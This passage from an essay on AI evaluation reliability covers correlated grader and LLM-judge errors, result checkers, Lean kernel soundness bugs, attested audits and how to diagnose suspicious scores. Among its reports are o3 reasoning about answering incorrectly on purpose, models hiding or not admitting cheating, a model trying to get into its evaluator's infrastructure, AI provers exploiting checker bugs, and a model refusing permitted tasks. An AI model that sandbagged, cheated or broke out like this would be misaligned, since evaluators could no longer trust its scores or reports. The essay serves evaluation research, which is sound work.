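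### A shared mistake that fits perfectly

Suppose both graders compare answers with the same stored key, and the key is wrong for 20% of the tasks. When an agent gives the right answer to one of those tasks, each grader treats it like any other wrong answer. Agent A could then have solved all 1,000 tasks. The graders would have treated 800 of its answers as right and 200 as wrong, which produces exactly the counts in the table. The same counts fit a whole range of possibilities:

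| Share of tasks with a wrong stored answer | A's true success rate | B's true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% |
| 10% | 89% | 33% |
| 20% | 100% | 37.5% |

The table assumes that the agents never give the wrong stored answer and that B does equally well on both kinds of task. The method has found the share of answers that match the key, which is the true success rate only if the key is right. Adding more graders with the same key wouldn't help, because they would all mark the same answers wrong.

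Two graders and two agents leave no spare numbers for testing the assumptions. Four graders and one agent give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so a poor fit could reveal that some graders tend to err on the same cases. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, studied how well this works for medical tests. They simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and generated 1,000 datasets in each of 504 settings.

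The usual checks detected a problem in 65 to 74% of cases. But they identified the pair at fault only 10 to 12% of the time, and they flagged the third and fourth tests, which were independent, 50 to 65% of the time. This probably happens because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. The two linked tests agree often, so the method overestimates their sensitivity, which leaves the pattern in the other two unexplained.

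A more flexible model can allow for shared errors, but someone has to choose its form. Albert and Dodd (2004) compared such models in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. According to a summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency, they found that the estimates depend on which pattern of shared errors the model assumes, and that one can hardly ever tell from the data which pattern is right. They later found, according to the same summary, that the choice of model mattered little once a small percentage of patients also had a definitive test.

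The method still has value. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Evaluators of AI systems make the second mistake whenever they publish a pass rate from one grader without correcting for that grader's errors.

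### One judge, different agents

The assumption of constant error rates can fail separately, as it did in the delivery task, where the text comparison rejected more correct answers from an agent that sometimes added a unit. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite a similar problem with model judges. In an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, three judges of web-browsing agents had a sensitivity between 84% and 88% on the shortest third of transcripts and between 18% and 48% on the longest third. They caution that length alone may not be the cause.

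Suppose an evaluator measures a judge's sensitivity and specificity as 0.9 each. Agent C succeeds 60% of the time but writes long transcripts, on which the judge's sensitivity is only 0.7. The judge passes 46% of C's attempts, and the standard correction turns this into (0.46 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 45%. Agent D succeeds 50% of the time and writes short transcripts, on which the measured rates hold, so its corrected score is the correct 50%. The better agent ranks second, even though the evaluator calibrated the judge and corrected the scores. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues applied this correction 250 times, and it never ranked all four correctly.

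### Programs that failed together

Graders written by different people may not make independent errors. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, which relies on the same assumption of independence. Several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version faced a million tests. Different versions failed on the same inputs so often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, in a conclusion quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle. They limited this conclusion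 to the problem they had set. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, add that the individual versions were extremely reliable, so bad programming alone didn't explain the joint failures.

Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Suppose 2% of inputs are tricky, and two programs each fail on their own random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

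Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused some critics of misdescribing their work. Butler and Finelli later made an argument that doesn't depend on that experiment. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* points out that no experiment can justify assuming that very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, independence predicts a joint failure on one input in ten billion. One joint failure in a million tests would be strong evidence against independence, but finding none would show very little, because even a joint failure rate a thousand times higher than predicted would usually produce none.

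### Judges that fail together

Language models may have more in common than human programmers do, since their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

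All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If they had erred independently, the expected number would have been less than one. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings.

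A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to judges choosing the better of two responses. Their main panel used five small open models with two prompts each, and another consisted of three leading models from different companies:

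| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were right 91 to 93% of the time, far more often than the open ones, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation between two leading models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models.

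A panel can have a low number in the last column and still give good verdicts. The panel of three leading models had the most accurate majority vote on that test, at 93.3%. Adding open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's vote was right only 91.5% of the time. An evaluator who just wants good verdicts should therefore choose accurate judges. The correlation between judges matters when an evaluator treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, as Hui and Walter's method does.

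Errors in the reference answers may cause some of the correlation. Suppose three judges are each right 96% of the time and err independently, but 4% of the reference answers are wrong. Each judge will then appear to be right about 92% of the time, and the apparent errors of any two will have a correlation of 0.46, because a wrong reference answer makes both look wrong. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between one of these judges and a much weaker one would be about 0.1. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07 between leading and open models. The 4% is invented, so this doesn't prove that the reference answers cause the correlation, but the published figures fit that explanation about as well as they fit a weakness shared by the judges.

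Hossain and colleagues checked whether wrong labels could explain their results by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this check for the ten-judge panel, whose members were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. A few wrong labels make far more difference to the results for judges that are nearly always right.

### What disagreement proves

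An evaluator can learn something about graders' quality without assuming independence. If two graders disagree about whether an attempt succeeded, at least one of them is wrong. In the invented example, the graders disagree on 324 of A's 1,000 attempts. Together they made at least 324 errors, so one of them made at least 162 and is at most 83.8% accurate on A's work. An evaluator who requires 90% accuracy from both can therefore tell, without checking any answers, that at least one falls short.

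Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, generalises this into an alarm. The user sets a standard, such as being right more than half the time on every kind of item. A program then searches every possible answer key for one under which all the judges meet the standard. If it finds none, at least one judge must fall short, whatever the right answers are. The alarm doesn't identify which judge, but it gives no false alarms. It also works however strongly the judges' errors depend on each other, because the search includes every pattern of shared errors. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, proposed an earlier alarm of this kind for judges that choose between two labels.

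The paper's own example seems to contain a mistake. It uses 25 comparisons between the answers of two chatbots, X and Y, from a benchmark called MT-Bench. GPT-4 and a panel of the researchers who built the benchmark had each labelled them "X", "Y" or "tie". Corrada-Emmanuel states that no answer key lets both judges be right more than half the time on all three labels. But the published counts allow this one:

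| GPT-4's choice | Panel's choice | Comparisons | A possible right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 3 | X |
| X | Y | 2 | X |
| Y | Y | 10 | Y |
| Tie | X | 1 | X |
| Tie | Y | 6 | X for one, Y for three, tie for two |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

With this key, GPT-4 is right on 5 of the 7 comparisons that X should win, 10 of the 13 that Y should win, and all 5 ties. The panel is right on 4, 13 and 3, respectively. Both meet the standard on every label, so the alarm should not have gone off. The error in the example doesn't affect the principle.

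Two judges who agree on every attempt may both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarm to an error-correcting code that can detect only some errors, and says it can't give a warning when all the judges share the same mistaken idea of the truth. If the answer key is counted as another judge, a disagreement could equally well come from an error in the key.

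Methods that assume graders err independently can sometimes reveal a problem by producing impossible results. In the invented example, grader 1 wrongly passes 20% of failed attempts and grader 2 wrongly passes 10%. If their errors are independent, both graders pass 2% of failed attempts. If grader 1 also passes every failed attempt that grader 2 passes, this overlap rises to 10%. The Hui–Walter calculation then gives grader 2 a specificity of 101%, which is impossible. With an overlap of 6%, all the results are possible values, but the estimate for agent B is 36% when the truth is 30%.

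*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) builds this kind of self-check into a method for three judges and reports a similar error. In one test, 40% of the items belonged to a certain class. The method's estimate of 21.1% looked reasonable but was further off than the 44.7% given by counting majority votes.

### Information from outside the verdicts

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if an evaluator makes no assumption about how the judges' errors depend on each other, the true success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, however many judges and verdicts there are. The judges might produce each pattern of verdicts as often for right answers as for wrong ones, and the verdicts would then carry no information about which answers are right. Assuming that right answers get at least as many passes as wrong ones doesn't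 help, because the numbers could still be equal.

Outside knowledge of the judges' accuracy does help. Suppose a panel passes a share w of all attempts by some fixed rule, such as a majority vote. If the rule has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, Chen and colleagues show that the success rate must lie between

(w + b − 1) / b and w / a

For a pass rate of 40% and limits of 0.9, the range is 33% to 44%, the same as for a single grader. It is valid even if all the judges make identical mistakes, because it depends only on the accuracy of the final verdict.

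The source of the two limits does matter, because calibrating the judges on one agent's transcripts and applying the result to another's recreates the problem with agents C and D. Ameur and colleagues recommend that the evaluator pick attempts at random from each agent's own results and have people grade them. Suppose a judge passes 600 of an agent's 1,000 attempts, and people check a random 100. They find nine false passes and ten false failures, so the judge has undercounted by one success per hundred attempts, and the corrected success rate is 61%. This works whatever causes the judge's errors, because every attempt has the same chance of being checked. With only 100 checks, however, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 70%.

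The human graders may also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that, in that case, a judge's measured sensitivity is its agreement with the people who graded the sample, not with the truth. A formula can correct for the people's errors if their error rates are known, but it requires the judge and the people to err independently given the truth. If two graders and a person all consult the same faulty key, they will agree, and the random audit will confirm the wrong success rate.

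A procedure can separate measurement errors from real failures, but only under an assumption, such as independent errors, a minimum accuracy or a trustworthy sample of labels. The verdicts can sometimes refute the assumption, as when two graders disagree too often for both to be as accurate as assumed, but they can't confirm it. Like the background assumptions in Duhem's problem, it needs support from other evidence. For example, to justify treating two graders' errors as independent, an evaluator would have to find out how each grader works and whether they use the same answer key.

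## Which parts of an evaluation can be proved correct?

An evaluator can prove some of the assumptions behind a score instead of supporting them with statistics. A short program can confirm that an individual answer is right. A mathematical proof can show that a grader follows its specification on every possible answer, and a signed record can show which model, data and code produced a result. None of these methods can show that the specification itself is right.

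### Answers that come with evidence

Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. If a program claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a grader can multiply the two numbers without knowing how the program found them. The grader doesn't need an answer key, which could contain errors. If the task asks for prime factors, the grader must also check that each factor is prime. For example, 7 × 143 equals 1,001, but 143 isn't prime because it equals 11 × 13.

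*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) started a theory of such checks. Its checker examines a program's output on one input and can run the program on other inputs to test whether that output is correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) summarises the checker's guarantees. The checker almost certainly accepts the output if the program is correct on every input, and almost certainly rejects it if the output is wrong. If the output is correct but the program fails on some other input, the checker may accept or reject it. A rejection therefore reveals a bug in the program but doesn't prove that this output is wrong.

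McConnell and colleagues prefer certifying algorithms, which return each answer with a "witness", or evidence that the answer is correct. A separate checker accepts the answer only if the witness proves it right for the given input. Suppose we want to split a group of people into two teams with no pair of rivals on the same team. If the program answers "yes", the witness is the two teams. If it answers "no", the witness is an odd number of people in a ring, each a rival of the next, such as three people who are all rivals of one another. People in such a ring can't alternate between two teams, so the checker only has to count them and confirm that the rivalries exist.

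Mehlhorn and Näher adopted this approach after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. A LEDA program that tested whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines wrongly returned "no" for some networks. Users accepted the "no" without evidence partly because they knew the underlying algorithm was correct. The repaired program supplies a witness for either answer. It has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. Another LEDA program has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

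An accepted witness proves that a particular answer is right, but the program that produced it could still fail on another input. A rejected witness shows that either the answer or the witness is wrong. A benchmark that asked agents for witnesses could therefore produce false reds, because an agent might find the right answer but write down its evidence badly.

### Why checking the order isn't enough

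Suppose an agent has to sort the list 95, 88, 102, 88. A grader might check only that the numbers in the output never decrease, which McConnell and colleagues describe as a common pitfall. The table shows what that check and two others would miss:

| Output | In order | Same length as the input | Same distinct values | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88, 88, 95, 102 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | Yes | No | No | No |
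| 88, 95, 102 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 88, 95, 95, 102 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent that produced the last row dropped one 88 and repeated the 95, but its output still passes all three checks. To catch this error, the grader has to compare how many times each value occurs.

One solution is to ask the agent for a witness, such as each item's original position. For the correct output, the positions are 2, 4, 1, 3. The grader checks that the input holds the listed values at those positions and that each position appears exactly once.

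UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a check that needs no witness. It turns each list into a polynomial, which for the input is

(x − 95)(x − 88)(x − 102)(x − 88)

Reordering the items doesn't change the polynomial, but dropping or replacing one does. The grader picks a random value of x and compares the results. At x = 100, the input gives −1,440 and the last row of the table gives −600, so the grader detects the error. Two different polynomials of this size can agree at no more than four values of x. If the grader picks x from a million possibilities, it will miss an error at most four times in a million.

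Either method needs a copy of the input that the agent can't change. Otherwise, the agent could delete an item from both files and the comparison would still succeed.

Sorting is an unusually easy case, because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. McConnell and colleagues found that writing checkers exposed hidden assumptions in their own specifications. One program, for example, worked only if every point in a network had a connection. They also proved that any deterministic program has a certifying version, provided someone can prove the program correct. The witness then contains the program, that proof and a record of the run. They admit this construction is impractical. It also doesn't help with a task like writing a good summary, where nobody has a precise definition of correctness.

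### A grader proved to meet its specification

Formal verification gives a mathematical proof of how a program behaves on every input. For the March question in the delivery task, the theorem could be:

for every answer a, the grader passes a if and only if |number(a) − 96.12| ≤ 0.01

Here, number(a) is the number that the text a represents under the specification. A grader that compared answers character by character couldn't satisfy this theorem, because it would reject "96.120". Testing with fifty correct controls can only put an upper bound on how often a grader rejects right answers, whereas the proof allows no exceptions.

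However, the specification itself may be wrong. If it treats any text containing letters as having no number, a grader that rejects "96.12 minutes" meets it. If someone types 69.12 into the specification instead of 96.12, the grader can still be proved to meet it.

Proving a whole program correct is often too difficult, so Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, instead proved the correctness of the checkers that test a program's outputs. They verified checkers for LEDA programs, using one tool for the code and another for the mathematics behind it. Users then have to trust only the checker, however complicated the original program is.

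*Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes how a project checked a computer-generated proof with a 27 GB log of about 70 million steps. A small checker could read the log, but someone might question the checker, then whatever checked the checker, in an "endless loop of validations". The project therefore extracted its checker automatically from a formal proof of the underlying theory. This greatly shortens the series of checks, although users still rely on the proof software and the computer that runs it.

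None of this works yet for a language model that judges free text. A proof needs a specification of which verdict is right for each answer, and evaluators use a model judge mainly because they can't write that specification.

### Tasks graded by a proof assistant

Mathematics benchmarks can use a proof assistant such as Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check, to grade answers. Lean includes large, complicated programs that search for proofs, but a much smaller program called the kernel checks the finished proof against fixed rules of logic. A mistake in the search programs should therefore lead to a rejected proof rather than an accepted proof of a false theorem. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration that used Lean, describes a verified proof as trustworthy provided that the kernel is correct.

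The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stronger checks when a proof's author may be trying to cheat, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. The strongest check uses a tool called comparator. The evaluator writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment. It then rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel, a separately written checker such as nanoda, or both, and confirms that the submission proves the theorem in the trusted file. The benchmark lean-eval, in Lean's package registry, works this way. According to Lean's page on comparator, users still have to trust the operating system, the hardware and the isolation.

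In July 2026, the kernel turned out to have serious bugs. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a malicious program could use this bug to get any theorem accepted unless the user checked the proof through comparator.

Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid and exploited a different kernel bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report on 28 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that the bug could be exploited even through comparator. Nanoda didn't have this bug but had recently had a different one, and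 Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Two independently written checkers can therefore accept the same invalid proof without sharing a bug, if an attacker looks for a weakness in each.

A later release closed three more routes to a false proof, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using internal models, according to the Lean Language Reference. All three needed a deliberately constructed input, so they cast little doubt on proofs that people write in good faith. They are more of a concern when the proofs come from an AI system that developers reward for getting proofs accepted. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an older Lean bug that let a command report success when the kernel had not checked any theorem. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

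### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement in the file. Someone has to translate each problem from ordinary language into that statement, and mistakes in the translation can be easy to miss. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

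The original problem can also be wrong. One problem in a benchmark called ProverBench concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The task is to prove that if u = y − 2x, then x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3. The values x = 4 and y = 15 satisfy the equation and make u equal to 7, but 4 + 7√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct expression is u + x√3, which gives 7 + 4√3 = (2 + √3)². Because the problem swaps x and u, it has no valid proof as written.

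Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of these came with mechanical proof of a defect. Neither figure gives an error rate, because many of the versions contain the same problems. Half of the 398 also appear to come from one kind of fault in ProverBench, where files assumed statements without proving them.

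To see how such faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with proven defects that made them unsolvable. Two models solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Other faults make a problem easier than intended. When the researchers replaced weakened statements in ProofNet with corrected ones, the models they tested scored lower.

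Even experts find it difficult to judge whether a formal statement is faithful. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a ProofNet exercise in linear algebra as an example of a missing condition. The formal version omits the textbook's assumption that a space V has finitely many dimensions, which they consider essential to the result. But the result holds without it, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, a standard theorem that follows from one of Lean's built-in axioms. The formal version is therefore true and more general than the textbook's.

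The same gap affects new mathematics. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, discuss the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of which came with Lean proofs. The catalogue of formal proofs includes a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis and lists its own review status as unchecked. If the Lean kernel accepts a proof, the statement in the file is a theorem, but a mathematician still needs to confirm that the statement and its definitions express the result OpenAI claims.

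### Proof of what ran

A valid proof in Lean doesn't show who wrote it, so a company could present a person's work as its model's. Attestation addresses this kind of doubt by recording what happened inside protected hardware. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment, an isolated and encrypted part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. An audit runs as follows:

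1. The hardware starts the environment from a published software image and signs a record of that image.
2. The model's owner and the auditor check the signature, then send in the model, the audit code and the test data in encrypted form.
3. The environment runs the audit and computes a hash of each input, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. It signs a statement that links the hashes to the result and publishes it in a public log.

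This would expose the employee in the first section who copied last month's score into this month's report, because the hash of the model wouldn't match. It could also help with leaderboards that mix scores from different versions of the grading code, since each version has its own hash.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 questions from MMLU and on two other tests. The protected runs used ordinary processors (CPUs), for which the team compressed the model to 4-bit precision. The graphics processor (GPU) ran a more precise version:

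| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected CPU, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Ordinary GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the protected run cost 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The second figure seems to be the ratio of unprotected CPU cost to GPU cost. By the prices in the table, the protected run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version built on GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

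Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon's cloud business in the prototype. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by proving mathematically that someone performed a computation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used them to show that a model with fixed, private weights had produced certain outputs on a test set. A customer could later demand a proof that the same weights had produced a particular answer.

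South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including a GPT-2-style language model. Each token that a language model generates needs its own proof, so long answers take a lot of computation to prove. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

Such a proof shows that a model with this score exists, but not how the model got the score. A developer could train a model on the test answers and still give a valid proof of its results. South and colleagues call the choice of dataset critical and note that someone still has to audit the code that calculates accuracy.

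### A genuine certificate for a wrong score

Suppose the second team in the delivery example attests its evaluation. The hardware records the hashes of the agent, the delivery records and the grader, runs all five tasks and signs a score of 40%. Every signature is valid, and nobody has altered anything. But the grader still rejects two correct answers, "96.12 minutes" and "90.5", so the signed score is below the agent's true success rate of 80%. If the team repairs the grader and repeats the run, it will get an equally valid certificate for 80%, with a different hash for the grading code.

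The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. Its MMLU score was 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding answers the code couldn't parse, which implies about 52 unreadable answers out of 500. The hardware would sign either score, depending on which rule the auditor put in the code.

Attestation also covers only the run that someone chose to publish. The compressed model's scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three CPU setups, a spread that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. A company could repeat an audit and publish the best result unless the log had to include every attempt.

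The table compares these methods by whether they can establish integrity (the stated evaluation ran unaltered), correctness (the code follows its specification) and validity (the specification supports the claim):

| Method | Integrity | Correctness | Validity | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result checker with a witness | No | For each answer it accepts | No | The checker |
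| Formally verified grader | No | For every possible answer | No | The proof software, the compiler and the hardware |
| Proof assistant | No | For each proof it accepts | No | The kernel and the translation of the problem |
| Attestation | For one run | No | No | The hardware's maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | For one run | No | No | The cryptography and the software that implements it |

An evaluator can combine methods, for example by attesting a run of a verified grader. That would cover integrity and correctness but not validity, because every row has "No" in the validity column.

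### Why narrow guarantees can be worth having

People who build these tools can reply that not everything needs a proof, because proving one part lets reviewers spend their time on the rest. For noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who wants to check whether the formal results match the claims has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The reader also needs to read the definitions behind those statements, but Lean's kernel has already checked the long chains of reasoning, where human reviewers are most likely to make mistakes.

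Proving parts of an evaluation correct can make a reported failure much stronger evidence that the agent was unable to do the task. In the earlier calculation for the delivery task, with four background assumptions that were each 95% likely to hold, a reported failure meant only a 37% chance that the agent was unable. If the evaluator could prove that the prompt arrived intact, the records were readable and the grader worked, only the stored answer would remain in doubt, and that chance would rise to 69%.

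People may mistake a narrow guarantee for a broad one. Researchers often treat Lean benchmarks as reliable simply because a machine checks every proof, which is partly why Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote their paper. A certificate is less likely to mislead if it names the exact statement or code it covers, so that readers can judge what remains unproved.

That remedy fails when the code is secret. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, auditors can show their code and data only to regulators, which stops developers from preparing for the test. Everyone else can confirm that a program with a certain hash produced the score, but can't read the program to see whether it would reject "96.12 minutes".

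## How should a suspicious pass or failure be investigated?

Proofs and signed records rule out some explanations of a result, but an evaluator who doubts a particular verdict still has to choose among the rest. If an agent fails the March question in the delivery task, it may be unable to do the calculation, or one of four other things may have happened. Each explanation leads an investigator to expect different evidence:

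| Explanation of a failure | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The agent couldn't do the task | It had what it needed, kept trying, and made a mistake that a reader can point to |
| The pipeline was at fault | A correct answer, sent through the same harness, fails too |
| The agent lacked a tool, time or tokens | The same agent passes once someone installs the tool or raises the limit |
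| The agent refused | It declines in words, or stops calling tools with plenty of budget left |
| The agent underperformed on purpose | It does worse when the prompt says that a high score will have unwelcome consequences |

Anthropic's test for the top row is that failures should seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. It is fair to fail an agent that answers 69.12 instead of 96.12, but unfair to fail one for saving a correct script in a folder the task never ruled out.

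An error message in the transcript doesn't prove that a missing tool caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks, but they recommend first comparing how often a problem appears in passes and in failures. If "command not found" appears in 60% of failed attempts and 60% of successful ones, agents can evidently work around it. Removing the obstacle is a stronger test. Researchers at Transluce, which makes the transcript-reading tool Docent, installed some missing Python packages, and performance on a cybersecurity evaluation rose by 10%.

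Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is the hardest of the five to establish. Kirgis and colleagues describe a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would count against it and that it "should intentionally answer incorrectly". Evidence is rarely this direct, and even reasoning like this doesn't show that a wrong answer was deliberate, because in another case o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly.

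A score well below chance is another clue. On 100 questions with four options each, an agent guessing at random would get ten or fewer right less than once in a thousand tests. An agent with that score probably has some information about the right answers and is avoiding them. Otherwise, the pipeline may have shifted the answer labels by one place, which an investigator can check by comparing a few questions with the key.

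A suspicious pass has at least four explanations:

| Explanation of a pass | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The agent did the task | When someone changes the data, it gets the new answer right, as a calculation by hand confirms |
| The grader is too lenient | A deliberately wrong answer passes too |
| The answer leaked | The transcript shows the agent reading the answer, and it fails once someone removes the source |
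| The agent took a shortcut | Its work passes the tests it could see but fails extra ones that it couldn't |

An agent's own account of how it passed may be unreliable. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning.

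Several explanations can apply to the same attempt. AISI once ran a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model under test wrote code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. If this had produced a pass, the pass would have come from a shortcut. A recorded failure would not have measured the model's skill either, because nobody could have solved the task.

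### Weighing up a sharp drop

An investigator can't run every check on every result, so it helps to estimate how suspicious a result is. Suppose an agent passed 80% of a large set of delivery tasks last month and passes 40% today. From experience, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that any given run contains a serious pipeline fault. A fault of this kind would produce such a drop with probability 0.9. Without a fault, the probability is 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault given the drop is

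(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%

The evaluator now sends the reference solutions through the harness, and they pass. That would happen with probability 0.1 if there were a fault and 0.99 if there weren't, so the chance of a fault falls to

(0.67 × 0.1) / (0.67 × 0.1 + 0.33 × 0.99) ≈ 17%

This is still higher than the 10% the evaluator started with, so the clean check only partly offsets the evidence of a fault from the drop. If the reference solutions had failed, the chance of a fault would have risen to over 99%.

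The answer is only as accurate as the four probabilities. If the developers had just replaced the model behind the agent, a real drop might have a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.05, and the chance of a fault, given the drop, would be only 25%. The 0.1 also assumes that the reference solutions pass through the faulty part. They bypass the model's server, so the check can't detect a fault there, and passing it doesn't make such a fault less likely.

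### What transcripts reveal

The next step is usually to read what the agent did. UK AISI tested nine unnamed models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, giving each model ten attempts per task. The scores looked reasonable because newer models solved more tasks. AISI then examined the 6,390 transcripts, starting with a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks.

One model, labelled B4, had been refusing tasks. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically submitted these refusals as answers, and it called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. From the pass rate alone, the refusals would have looked like a lack of skill.

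Three other models were harder to interpret. They worked on a task for a while, then wrote long messages that declared it impossible or asked for help, and called their tools less and less. AISI calls this a soft refusal, but the same behavior could also mean that a model has run out of ideas. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to rerun the attempts with a different prompt or agent design and see whether the model solved more tasks. AISI's data don't show which problems such changes would have solved.

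AISI also counted tokens. It had set reasoning to "high" for every model that offered it, but the counts showed that two of those models barely used it. A reader could easily miss this in a single transcript because nothing there looks like an error.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a similar search for refusals on Cybench, prompted by a model's unexpectedly low score. They first looked for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many different ways for a word list to catch. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four groups, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Separating partial from persistent refusal matters because an agent can object at first and still make progress.

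They also suggest starting with the transcripts of attempts that came close to a limit, passes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Before the search, they removed empty and incomplete runs, which makes the data tidier but could discard the best evidence of a crashed server. Investigators should find out why those runs stopped before deleting them.

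### Zero out of a hundred

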